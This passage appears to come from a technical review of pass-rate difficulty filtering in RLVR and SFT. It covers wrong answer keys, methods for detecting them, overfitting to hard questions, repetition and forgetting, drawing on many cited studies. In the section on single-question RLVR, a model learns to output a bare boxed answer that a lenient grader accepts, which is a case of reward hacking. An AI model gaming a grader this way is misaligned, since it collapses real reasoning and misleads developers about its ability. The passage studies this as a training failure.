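|---|---|---|
| 12.7 (correct) | Yes | 73.4% |
| 12.8 | Yes | 74.8% |
| 4 | Yes | 57.0% |
| A large arbitrary number | No | 64.4% |

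The key of 12.8 did no visible harm, probably because a solution that ends in 12.8 is correct until the last step. The key of 4 gave worse results than the arbitrary number, even though both are wrong, because the model could learn to produce 4.

The arbitrary number probably taught the model nothing, because training with only a bonus for varied output gave almost the same score, 63.4%. All these results come from one question and use the best score reached during training.

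Yang and colleagues compared the two kinds of key on a larger scale, with a 4-billion-parameter model and 800 mathematics questions. The inactive keys were strings the model was unlikely to write, and the active keys were wrong answers it had just produced. These are the average scores after GRPO on six mathematics tests and on three tests of science and general knowledge.

| Wrong keys | Mathematics, inactive | Mathematics, active | Other tests, inactive | Other tests, active |
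|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 | 58.0 | 52.6 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |

Before training, the model averaged 24.8 in mathematics and 27.7 on the other tests. Active keys were worse at every level, and at 90% they left the model below its starting point. However, the active condition is harsher than a normal dataset, where wrong keys stay the same, because its keys changed to follow the model's latest mistakes.

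Inactive keys also lowered the scores. Raising their share from 10% to 50% lowered the mathematics score by 8.4 points, but raising it to 90% caused no further drop, even though only 80 questions then had correct keys. Some of these differences may be due to chance.

A wrong key that the model rarely matches can still harm training if nothing else provides a signal. When Zhu and Kang replaced every key with a random whole number, accuracy ended 6.7% to 27.8% below the starting model's. They do not isolate the cause, but lucky guesses may explain the drop. In their groups of 16 answers, a single match would score +3.87, and no rewards for correct answers elsewhere would offset it.

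### How many wrong keys training can tolerate

Studies of RLVR seem to disagree about how much wrong keys matter. Zhu and Kang replaced correct keys with wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had itself produced. Accuracy was 1.5 points lower than with correct keys when 10% of the keys were wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all were. They conclude that no level of error is safe. A loss of 1.5 points could be chance, but accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong keys rose, which is stronger evidence. With every key wrong, the model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format.

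Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that models tolerated more wrong keys. They replaced correct keys with the model's most common wrong answer and trained on up to 2,048 questions. In most settings, scores stayed close to those from correct keys until more than 30% of the keys were wrong. In mathematics and science, Qwen models kept their gains with up to 70% of the keys wrong, but Llama models got worse once half were wrong. A Qwen model also got worse on graph puzzles once half the keys were wrong.

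Wang and colleagues tested random wrong answer keys across their full training set. When too many keys were wrong, training on the whole set could produce a worse model than training on one good question.

Gupta and Joshi attribute much of the disagreement to the type of error. They contrast Zhu and Kang's result with a study that reversed the rewards on 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500 in that study, compared with 75.85% when all rewards were correct. Random reversals weaken the signal, but they do not consistently reward the mistakes a model already tends to make. Zhu and Kang's wrong keys consistently rewarded those mistakes. Their model earned 149% more reward with wrong keys than with correct ones because it only had to repeat its own errors.

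That does not explain the results of Rahman and colleagues, who also took wrong keys from the model's own answers. Part of the difference may be in the wording, since a drop of two or three points could be described as either "close" or a measurable loss.

The model and subject also matter. Qwen's mathematics models improve with almost any reward, so they are a poor test of whether answer keys matter. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

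Rahman and colleagues link a model's tolerance of wrong answer keys to what it learned before RLVR. In mathematics, their Llama model fitted wrong keys almost as easily as correct ones, and its reasoning often did not support its answers. After further pretraining on mathematical text and SFT on worked reasoning, a small Llama model could improve even when 70% of the keys were wrong.

For pass-rate filtering, the most important difference is where the errors were. Rahman and colleagues placed errors at random among questions that the model had solved between one and 15 times out of 16. The random placement left plenty of sound questions at every level of difficulty, and the range excluded zero-pass questions, where errors that occur naturally in answer keys collect. The study of reversed rewards also used randomly chosen questions.

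The wrong keys in Zhu and Kang's experiments are closer to what a difficulty filter collects, because they were only on questions the model had answered wrongly. But each of those keys was an answer the model had given, whereas many wrong keys in a zero-pass group are inactive. None of these experiments ranked a pool with natural errors by failure rate and then trained on the questions the model failed most often. The finding that training tolerates 30% wrong keys in a random sample therefore doesn't justify accepting 26% among the hardest questions.

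Naturally occurring errors did substantial harm in text-to-SQL training. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 BIRD examples and trained models on both versions. Across five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, training on the original version gave accuracy 5.7% to 12.1% lower than training on the corrected one. A pool with 3% wrong answer keys is much cleaner than BIRD, but a developer who trains only on questions the model fails in all 64 attempts can end up with a share of errors similar to BIRD's.

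Changing the training algorithm did not solve the problem of wrong answer keys. Zhu and Kang tested five variants of GRPO with half of the mathematics keys wrong, and all of them stayed 3.1% to 7.3% below ordinary GRPO with correct keys. Two of the variants used dynamic sampling, which discards the uniform groups that inactive keys produce but keeps the mixed groups from active ones.

### Finding and repairing faulty questions

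Dropping every zero-pass question removes all 300 questions with wrong keys from the example pool, but it also removes 857 sound questions. Other checks are meant to separate the two groups.

#### Compare the majority answer with the key

*Magistral* used the 16 attempts from its second, stronger probe to look for suspect keys. If most attempts gave the same answer and it contradicted the key, the developers dropped the question. On the sail question, 57.8% of attempts gave 12.7, so this test would catch the wrong key about 65% of the time. It would miss a wrong key when the model's answers are scattered or when the key matches the model's usual mistake.

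The test also discards sound questions on which the model keeps making the same mistake. For example, most attempts at Question C might subtract the multiples of 30 only once and give 233. The key of 200 is correct, and the question is worth keeping because the model sometimes gets it right. Such cases are common among hard questions. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the majority answer was wrong on 25.85% of MATH-500 questions and 73.33% of AIME 2024 questions.

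It is therefore safer to use the majority answer to choose which questions to check than to decide which to delete. Suppose the model has a clear majority answer on 80% of the pool's 300 wrong-key questions, and a clear but wrong one on 20% of the 857 sound zero-pass questions. Flagging every question with a clear majority answer would then select 411, of which 240 have wrong keys. Deleting all 411 would lose 171 sound questions, while checking them by hand would find most of the wrong keys with about a third of the work of checking all 1,157.

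For programming problems, *Magistral* repaired some tests instead of deleting them. The developers ran the available solutions on each test. If the solutions largely agreed but none matched the expected output, the developers replaced that output with the most common result.

Yang and colleagues correct keys during training by replacing a key with the model's majority answer, but only if that answer has become more frequent over time and has been the usual majority in earlier passes. With half the keys wrong, this raised the average mathematics score from 36.1 to 44.9 when the wrong keys were inactive and from 35.5 to 41.9 when they were active. More than 90% of the majority answers that met both conditions were correct.

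Replacing a key can do more harm than dropping the question, because a correct key may be replaced with a wrong answer that the model then learns. The theory behind the method assumes that the model is more likely to give the correct answer than the wrong one in the key, which is least certain on the hardest questions.

#### Compare a weak model with a strong one

Cheng and colleagues had a weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a stronger one from the Qwen3 family attempt each question 16 times. They dropped a question in any of these cases:

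- The weak model solved it at least 15 times.
- The strong model never solved it.
- The weak model solved it more often than the strong one.

The last rule is meant to catch wrong answer keys. Cheng and colleagues found that when the weak model does better than the strong one, the key is often wrong, and they suspect that the weak model memorised the faulty answer during earlier training. For science questions, where they trusted the data and the grader less, they also required the strong model's pass rate to be at least 50 percentage points above the weak model's. Difficulty filtering reduced the science set from 31,700 questions to 3,600.

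These rules also discard many sound questions. The second removes anything beyond the strong model's ability. The third is sensitive to chance. If both models have a true pass rate of 50%, the weak one will score higher on 43% of questions. The extra science rule would drop a question that the weak model never solves and the strong model solves 40% of the time, even though the base model might learn a lot from it. The comparison can also miss a wrong key that the strong model matches more often than the weak one.

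This requires 32 attempts per question, or 320,000 for the example pool. A developer could reduce that number by having the strong model attempt only the questions that the base model rarely or never solves.

#### Grade the failures again

If the grader is at fault, a second grader can recheck only the answers the first one rejected. Gupta and Joshi describe TinyV, a method in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model does this during training. It raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per step. The second grader may accept wrong answers, and the researchers did not report how often TinyV's did. A second grader also cannot find a wrong key, because it compares each answer with the same key.

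#### Ask experts

Experts can repair a question instead of discarding it. For the BIRD examples, Zhu, Choi and colleagues first had an AI reviewer, based on OpenAI's o3, test queries on the database and flag possible errors. SQL experts then corrected each example over two to four rounds. Their checklist included whether the question had only one interpretation and whether the reference query handled ties, duplicates and missing values correctly.

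Training a 235-billion-parameter model on the corrected examples instead of the original BIRD data made it 11% and 16% more accurate on two expert-corrected versions of a BIRD test. It was also 12% and 14% more accurate on two parts of another benchmark, Spider2.

Zhu, Choi and colleagues also had to fix the grader. It compared the results of two queries, so it could accept a wrong query that happened to return the right result on a particular database. On average, it accepted 32.8% of wrong queries. Kimi-K2.6, a larger model, remained 3–4% below human accuracy when trained on the corrected data alone. A better grader and extra rewards for using the background notes closed the gap. *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a post published by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that the final model exceeded the human score of 92.96% when it chose the most common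 result from 16 attempts.

Expert checking discards few sound questions, but it misses errors. Zhu, Choi and colleagues told their experts to change only what was clearly wrong, so some faulty examples probably remain. An expert can also replace a defensible answer key with one based on a different reading of the question, so both text-to-SQL teams had a second person verify each correction.

The main drawback of expert checking is the price. Having one expert check all 1,157 zero-pass questions in the example pool would cost about $231,000 at $200 per answer, the rate implied by The Information's report. Checking only the 411 that the majority test flags would cost about $82,000. A second expert would double either figure.

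## Overfitting to hard questions

Training on hard questions can fail to help even when the answer keys are correct. A model overfits when it improves on the selected questions but not on new ones. If training teaches a model to answer 3,600 to Question D, but the model still fails the same question about nine people, where the answer is 30,240, it has learned the answer without learning the method.

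The clearest sign of overfitting is a score that rises on the training questions but stays flat or falls on questions held out of training. Another warning sign is a large movement away from the starting model, which developers usually measure by KL divergence.

The training score also needs a fair baseline. In the example pool, the model failed all eight attempts at each of the hardest 1,000 questions, but its true pass rate on them averages about 6%. If the developer ran the unchanged model on them again, its score would seem to rise by about six points without any training.

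### Unknown facts in supervised fine-tuning

Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied overfitting with factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded a company. They first sorted the questions by repeated sampling, much as a pass-rate filter does. They put each question to Google's PaLM 2-S model in ten different prompts and sampled one answer per prompt at temperature 0 and 16 at temperature 0.5, for a total of 170 answers per question.

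| Class | Answers at temperature 0 | Answers at temperature 0.5 | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | Not used | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | Not used | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. They either stopped when the score on a separate development set peaked, after five to ten passes, or continued for 50 passes, by which time the model had learned every example.

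The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At the early stopping point it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown ones from the training set made almost no difference. After 50 passes they did clear harm. A simple formula fits the test scores closely (R² = 0.86):

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the number of known examples the model has learned, divided by the size of the training set, and u is the same fraction for unknown examples. If half the set is unknown, the predicted accuracy is 40.6% when the model has learned all the known examples and 36.4% when it has learned the unknown ones as well. The measured accuracy for such a set was higher but fell by about the same amount, from 43.0% with early stopping to 38.8% after 50 passes.

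Long training alone does not explain the drop, because models trained only on the known examples lost very little between early stopping and 50 passes. The harm also spread to seven kinds of facts absent from training, but the effect was weaker there (−3.0 instead of −8.3).

Gekhman and colleagues also trained the model on one class at a time. These are its scores, in percent, on all test questions and on those about highly known facts:

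| Training set | All, early stop | All, 50 passes | Highly known, early stop | Highly known, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |

The "maybe known" facts were the most useful, mainly because they improved the model's answers about other facts it knew unreliably. But with early stopping, the unfiltered mix did equally well. A hardest-first filter would choose the unknown facts, which gave the worst results. After 50 passes, training on them made the model wrong about almost half of the facts it had known best.

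### Why the model gives wrong answers

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) covers questions the model has never been able to answer. Kang and colleagues propose that when a model cannot work out the answer to a training example, it can still reduce its loss by learning what answers to such examples usually look like. It then gives the same kind of answer to other unfamiliar questions.

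One experiment used Llama 2 7B and MMLU, a multiple-choice test with options A to D. In one training set, the correct answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C, in equal numbers. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards half B and half C, whatever the right answer was. When the training answers covered all four letters equally, the predictions moved towards a quarter for each letter.

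The same effect can lead a model to answer "I don't know" when a question is unfamiliar. Kang and colleagues trained a model on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, after replacing the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know". The model then gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. When they used the same number of "I don't know" labels without regard to familiarity, the model gave that reply regardless of how familiar the test question was.

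Rewards can have a similar effect in reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues gave +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. When "I don't know" also earned −3, guessing could only increase the reward, and the model guessed. When it earned 0, answering had a positive expected reward only if the chance of being right was above 60%, and the model increasingly declined unfamiliar questions.

Gekhman and colleagues tried the same relabelling on a set that was half unknown. With early stopping, accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, and it stayed there after 50 passes. But the model answered only 58.7% of the questions, so out of every 100 it got about 36 right instead of 43, and 22 wrong instead of 57. That is a good trade where wrong answers are harmful, despite the lost correct answers.

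### Later tests with other models

Gekhman and colleagues used a single model, but Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with two Qwen 2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They trained the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on other well-known facts peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown ones. When trained without the unknown facts, it ended at 96%. The larger models ended at 85–86% with the unknown facts and 95–97% without them.

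New facts seem to interfere with stored facts about similar things, so a general habit of guessing does not fully explain these losses. Kaplan and colleagues taught the model facts about invented places, some with realistic names such as "Bergadena" and others with random identifiers. Learning a million facts about places with realistic names lowered performance on real places by up to 39 percentage points, while the same number about places with random identifiers lowered it by at most four. If the model had simply learned to guess, both sets should have done similar harm. Interference is compatible with the explanation from Kang and colleagues, which concerns questions the model could not answer in the first place.

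Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, compared five bands of pass rates. They trained on 1,920 facts from one band at a time, for only one epoch. The scores are averages over test facts from all five bands, with each band weighted equally.

| Starting model's pass rate on the training facts | LLaMA-3-8B | LLaMA-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
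| 0% | 45.5 | 40.8 |
| Above 0%, up to 25% | 52.7 | 51.0 |
| Above 25%, up to 50% | 57.5 | 54.9 |
| Above 50%, up to 75% | 55.2 | 54.1 |
| Above 75% | 53.9 | 51.8 |

The middle of the range did best again, and zero-pass facts did worst by far. A single pass through the data was enough to cause harm. On zero-pass facts, LLaMA-3-8B scored 8.9 points lower after training on 1,920 examples than after 240. The KL divergence from the starting model also rose sharply beyond a certain amount of data, especially with facts the model knew poorly. Developers therefore need to watch the number of updates as well as the number of passes through the data.

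Answers in ordinary instruction data mix facts the model knows with facts it doesn't. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) split such answers into separate claims and checked whether Qwen3-4B could recall each one. The study then trained the model on versions that kept different shares of known claims, and asked the model for biographies of 500 people.

| Known share of the factual claims in training | Claims supported by evidence | Number of supported claims | Refusals |
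|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 |

Removing every unknown claim made the biographies more reliable, but the model refused far more often and stated fewer true facts in total. Raising the share of known claims from none to half made almost no difference to reliability, so removing only some of the unknown claims may achieve little.

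The warning from these results applies most strongly to zero-pass questions that depend on recall, and to solutions that use facts the model lacks. The results do not show that SFT on hard mathematics is harmful. A model cannot deduce an obscure person's birthplace, but it may know every step in a mathematical solution it failed to find. This may partly explain why *NebulaExp-8B* got better SFT results from hard mathematics questions than from easy ones.

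### One question at a time in RLVR

In RLVR, the risk comes from hard questions that the model occasionally solves for the wrong reasons. To study single questions, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on each of 30 problems: ten easy (8 of 8 attempts correct), ten medium (1 to 7) and ten hard (0).

| Problem trained on | Average reward at start | Average reward at end | MATH-500, range | MATH-500, mean | Mean of five tests |
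|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | – | 64.0 | 31.1 |
| Easy | 0.70–0.88 | 0.99 | 65.0–68.6 | 66.3 | 35.1 |
| Medium | 0.59–0.81 | 0.99–1.00 | 64.6–72.0 | 67.3 | 35.5 |
| Hard | 0.00–0.43 | 0.00–1.00 | 48.0–71.4 | 63.5 | 32.6 |

Training on the hard problems had unpredictable results. Three of the problems never earned a reward, and the models trained on them stayed within 1.2 points of the starting score on MATH-500. The other seven models all reached a training reward of at least 0.98, but four ended above the starting score and three below it. One of these seven scored 71.4 and another scored 48.0, a difference that could not be seen in their training rewards.

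The difficulty labels are rough. The easy and medium problems had similar rewards at the start, so the experiment provides little evidence about the difference between them. The best hard problem began with an average reward of 0.43, so it was probably a moderately difficult problem that the model happened to fail eight times. Without it, the hard group's mean on MATH-500 drops to 62.6.

In one of the damaging cases, the problem asked for an angle and the correct answer was 40. The model sometimes wrote "40" in a box with no reasoning, and the grader accepted it. GRPO strongly reinforces a rare success however the model reached it, so the bare answer became more common. Over 58 steps, the average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and the model's MATH-500 score fell from 65.0% to 48.4%. Most of the shortening happened in the first 20 steps, before accuracy fell, so a sudden drop in response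 length is a useful early warning.

Other harmful problems had incorrect answer keys. For example, the key for a question about the cost of 14 days of pills gave the cost of a single day.

The paper also reports how far the model moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. The model reached a high reward on a hard problem only with a much larger KL divergence than on an easy or medium one. The published curves show just one problem from each class, so this difference may not hold for hard problems in general.

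Training on a single problem exaggerates the danger of overfitting, because a normal run uses many questions, which limits the influence of any one accidental success. A small set of very hard questions limits it less. At any given step, few of these questions produce both correct and incorrect answers, so each accidental success has more effect on the update.

### Repeating the same solutions

Filtering also encourages developers to repeat questions. If a developer cuts the example pool from 10,000 questions to 1,000 but keeps the same number of updates, the model sees each question ten times instead of once. Developers often train on small SFT sets for several passes. The s1 recipe makes five, and LIMO, a similar recipe, makes 15.

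Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, tested whether repetition does damage that appears only later. Three copies of Qwen3.5-9B-Base trained on the model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems, for the same number of updates:

- The "drilled" model saw 579 solutions, one per problem, an average of 7.7 times each.
- The "once-trained" model saw 4,480 different solutions once each.
- The "fresh-solution" model saw the same 579 problems as often as the drilled model, but usually with a different correct solution each time.

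Sheikh then trained each model on unrelated data. The mildest test was one pass through 8,544 everyday instructions. Two harsher tests used 20 updates at three times the learning rate, one on some of the same instructions and the other on puzzles paired only with their answers. The table shows accuracy on 221 held-out mathematics problems.

| Model | Before later training | One pass of instructions | Harsh instructions | Harsh bare answers |
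|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drilled | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% | 22.5% |
| Once-trained | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Fresh-solution | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% |

The drilled model showed no loss on held-out problems until the later training began. The fresh-solution model trained on just as few problems and showed no such loss, so the cause was the repeated text, not the small number of questions. Further runs and other models showed an effect in the same direction, but its size varied a lot. Across different sets of drilled problems, the extra loss under harsh instructions ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points.

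The drilled model had also moved further from its starting point, but distance alone does not explain the damage. Sheikh trained another model on low-temperature solutions without repeating them. It moved about three quarters as far and did not become fragile.

Most of the lost ability was easy to restore. After the harsh instructions, five updates on 160 new reasoning examples closed 98% of the gap to the once-trained model. Mixing a little of the original data into later training also helped. In a gentler test, drawing 6.25% of each batch from the original data cut the extra loss from 13.1 points to 1.1.

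Sheikh limits the claim to later training without such replay, and to skills that the model already had. When the model had to learn something new, multiplying in base 7 within a token limit, the main harm from repetition appeared during the first training. By the end of it, the drilled model solved 37.9% of held-out problems, against 66.3% for the once-trained model. All the experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, so full fine-tuning could behave differently. The drilled problems were a random subset, not the hardest ones.

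Repetition can still help in the short term. Sheikh cites an experiment in which training repeatedly on 400 examples gave better results, measured immediately after training, than training once on 128 times as many.

### Choices that reduce overfitting

The number of passes over the data is the simplest thing to control in SFT on worked solutions. In Sheikh's main experiment, about three passes did little harm and about eight did a lot. Two other models were already fragile after three, so no number is safe for every model. A developer who expects to train the model further should test it after a short round of that training, because the score at the end of the first stage may look normal even if the model is fragile.

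Using several solutions per question allows more training passes with less repeated text, but collecting them takes more attempts for hard questions. To collect eight correct solutions to a question, a model with a 50% pass rate needs about 16 attempts on average, and one with a 10% pass rate needs about 80. For questions the model never solves, the solutions must come from a stronger model or a person.

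RLVR avoids some of this problem because the model writes new attempts each time it sees a question. Sheikh used the harsh bare-answer test on a model trained by reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task, and its accuracy fell only from 78.1% to 74.7%. Two models trained repeatedly on that model's solutions lost about 70 points. However, a model that writes new attempts can still learn a shortcut, as happened with the problem whose answer was 40.

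Early stopping works only if the held-out questions represent everything the model should be able to do, so the developer should set them aside at random before filtering. In the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, continuing to train on unknown facts raised accuracy on unknown test facts from 0.6% to 3.2%, and on weakly known ones from 6.5% to 12.2%. The model trained for longer would therefore have scored higher on a test set of hard questions, even though its overall accuracy fell from 37.5% to 25.8%.

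Leaving out unknown facts is sensible when the aim is to teach a format or a way of answering, but it has a drawback even then. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only on highly known facts, accuracy on weakly known ones fell from about 15% to 5%. Including some "maybe known" facts may be better than keeping only highly known ones.

Relabelling with "I don't know" suits questions that depend on recall, but the developer needs to be confident that the model cannot recall the answer. Relabelling every zero-pass question in the example pool would train the model to give that answer to many questions it can sometimes solve.

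If the new facts matter, the developer can protect the old ones during training. Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty that grew as the model's output probabilities moved away from those of an early copy of the model. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model learned 93% of the unknown facts, and its accuracy on held-out known facts ended at 91% instead of 78%. Updating only the model's attention layers, which pass information between tokens, kept that accuracy at 93%, but the model learned just 1% of the new facts.

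A simpler approach is to add known facts to the training data. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports fewer wrong answers after adding a small number of known examples late in training. However, *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that fine-tuning on facts about new people quickly damaged what the model had learned about others, and that mixing in the old facts only partly prevented the loss.

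## Distribution shift: forgetting easy questions and transfer between difficulty levels

A filtered training set contains a different mix of questions from the one the model will receive in use, a difference called distribution shift. Hardest-first selection creates this shift by design, and the harm depends on how well the model handles the questions left out. Training on hard questions might make the model worse at easy ones, or teach it little that helps with them.

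Small losses on easy questions matter because the pool contains so many easy questions. In the example pool, the model's average pass rate is 64%. Raising the 1,500 questions with a 10% pass rate to 40% would add 4.5 points to that average. A fall from 95% to 86% on the 5,000 easy questions would cancel that gain.

### The filter as a set of weights

Let P(x) be the share of question x in the original pool, and r(x) its measured pass rate. Any filter that looks only at pass rates multiplies each share by a weight:

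Q(x) = P(x) · w(r(x)) / Z

Here Q(x) is the question's share of the training mix, w is the weight the filter gives to each pass rate, and Z is the average weight over the pool, which makes the new shares add up to 1. For a simple cut, w is 1 for the questions kept and 0 for those dropped, so Z is the fraction kept. The weights can also lie between 0 and 1. For example, *When Should a VLM Look?* keeps a random half of the questions with a perfect score, so w is 0.5 for those.

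The weight depends only on pass rate, but it also changes the share of anything related to pass rate, such as topic:

new share of a topic = old share × (average weight in the topic / average weight in the pool)

Suppose 6,000 questions in the example pool are arithmetic, like Questions A and B, and 4,000 are counting problems, like C, D and E. The model fails the counting problems more often.

| True pass rate | Arithmetic | Counting |
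|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 0.1 | 400 | 1,100 |
| 0 | 100 | 400 |

After eight attempts per question, about 278 arithmetic questions and 879 counting questions are zero-pass. The zero-pass rate is 22.0% among counting questions and 11.6% across the whole pool, so training only on zero-pass questions raises the share of counting from 40% to 76% (40% × 22.0/11.6). Less strict selection changes the balance less.

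| Questions kept | Number | Arithmetic | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 to 7 right out of 8 | 5,514 | 56% | 44% |
| 1 to 4 right out of 8 | 2,754 | 43% | 57% |
| None right | 1,157 | 24% | 76% |

If the trained model then does better on a counting test, the developer cannot tell whether the improvement came from the difficulty of the questions or just from the extra counting practice.

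The length of the training text changes in the same way. Suppose solutions average 200 tokens for the easy questions, 400 for those with a 50% pass rate and 800 for the rest. The average is then 380 tokens over the whole pool, 524 with the one-to-four rule and nearly 800 for the zero-pass questions. A model fine-tuned on those solutions may start to write long answers to simple questions.

Question format affects which questions are selected because some formats make guessing easier. A model that guesses at random among four options has only a 10% chance of failing all eight attempts at a question it can't solve, but it will almost certainly fail all eight if the same question asks for a number. Keeping only questions the model always fails therefore removes most of the impossible multiple-choice questions but keeps nearly all the impossible open ones.

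A developer can prevent the change in topics by ranking the questions within each topic. Choosing 1,000 questions in the original proportions would mean taking the hardest 600 in arithmetic and the hardest 400 in counting. The arithmetic part would contain all 278 questions that the model never solved and 322 that it solved once or twice, so the whole set would be a little easier.

Weights can also correct an imbalance during training, but only for questions still in the set. If a question's w is zero, no later weighting can bring it back, and the model's performance on it then depends entirely on training with other questions.

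### Whether training on hard questions erases easy ones

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on easy questions, hard questions or the full set of 7,500 training questions from MATH. To sort the questions, they trained the model on all of them, then had the trained model attempt each one 64 times. They removed the questions it never solved and divided the rest by pass rate.

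Their hard questions are therefore ones that the model can learn to solve at least occasionally. A filter based on the starting model's failures would also select impossible questions and questions with wrong answer keys, so its hard set would probably work less well.

The table shows pass@128 after 512 steps. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, which is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ for a question with pass rate p.

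| Training questions | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| Full set | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Hard | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |
| Easy | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |

Training on hard questions barely changed the scores. The gain on MATH-500 was one question, and Nguyen and colleagues ran each setting only once. Training on easy questions or on the full set lowered all three scores, which is a clearer result.

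A second model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, fell from 61.0 to 57.8 on OlympiadBench when trained on the hard questions, and from 61.0 to 50.4 when trained on the full set instead. Leaving out the easy questions did not cause the drop, since the model lost more when they were included.

*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that learning some problems in RLVR can lower a model's chance of solving others. It attributes this to the model converging on a narrow set of solution strategies. Its proposed remedy, concentrating training on problems the model is unlikely to solve, improved pass@k.

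However, pass@128 does not detect most ordinary forgetting. If a question's pass rate falls from 95% to 5%, its pass@128 stays above 99%, even though a user who asks once would now usually get a wrong answer.

Average accuracy is more sensitive. It fell on MATH-500 when Nguyen and colleagues extended training on the hard questions from 512 to 2,048 steps. Pass@128 kept rising on the test questions that the starting model had never solved, but it fell overall because the model lost the ability to solve some questions it could solve before.

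A small experiment with images of handwritten digits showed the same trade-off. The researchers trained a network on a set where some digits were much more common than others. In the main version, their formula gives the most common digit about 41% of the images and the rarest less than 3%. They then trained the network further with GRPO, rewarding correct labels. Training mostly on rare digits raised pass@k at first and lowered it later, while the loss on common digits grew steadily. When the network started from random weights instead, pass@k did not fall.

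### Losing and restoring mastered questions

In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed individual questions during a single training run. They call a question mastered when all its rollouts are correct. GRPO gets no signal from a mastered question, but updates from other questions still change the weights the model uses to answer it.

Researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which reads images and text, on 123,000 questions that a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, had failed in all four attempts. The questions were therefore selected for their difficulty to a different model from the one being trained.

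During training, the researchers gave the model some mastered questions again. In 269 of 1,275 such reviews (21%), the model failed at least one of eight new attempts. This would happen about as often if the model had a constant 97% chance of passing each attempt, so the figure alone is weak evidence of forgetting.

Qin and colleagues provide more convincing evidence from a controlled comparison. They started from the same checkpoint and reviewed the same mastered questions either immediately or after a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. The share of questions answered correctly in all 16 attempts was lower with delayed review than with immediate review, and the gap grew with the delay. Sampling noise would affect both conditions, so it does not explain the difference.

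They also measured the effect of training on 700 validation questions, with 64 attempts at each. The table gives average pass rates, in percent.

| Starting pass rate | Questions | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 240 | 0 | 10.1 | 9.6 |
| Above 0%, up to 10% | 137 | 4.7 | 44.3 | 47.9 |
| Above 10%, up to 30% | 100 | 18.7 | 63.0 | 68.9 |
| Above 30%, up to 50% | 55 | 40.3 | 69.9 | 76.3 |
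| Above 50%, up to 70% | 43 | 59.1 | 83.5 | 90.2 |
| Above 70%, up to 90% | 38 | 80.6 | 85.9 | 88.3 |
| Above 90% | 87 | 98.1 | 97.8 | 98.1 |

Pass rates on the easiest questions hardly changed, even without review and with a training set chosen for difficulty. The losses were mostly on questions the model had solved only sometimes. Of the 292 questions with a starting pass rate above 0% and up to 50%, 32 had no correct answer in 64 attempts after ordinary GRPO, compared with 20 after GRPO with review. Some of these had probably started with only one or two correct answers, so they could have dropped to zero by chance.

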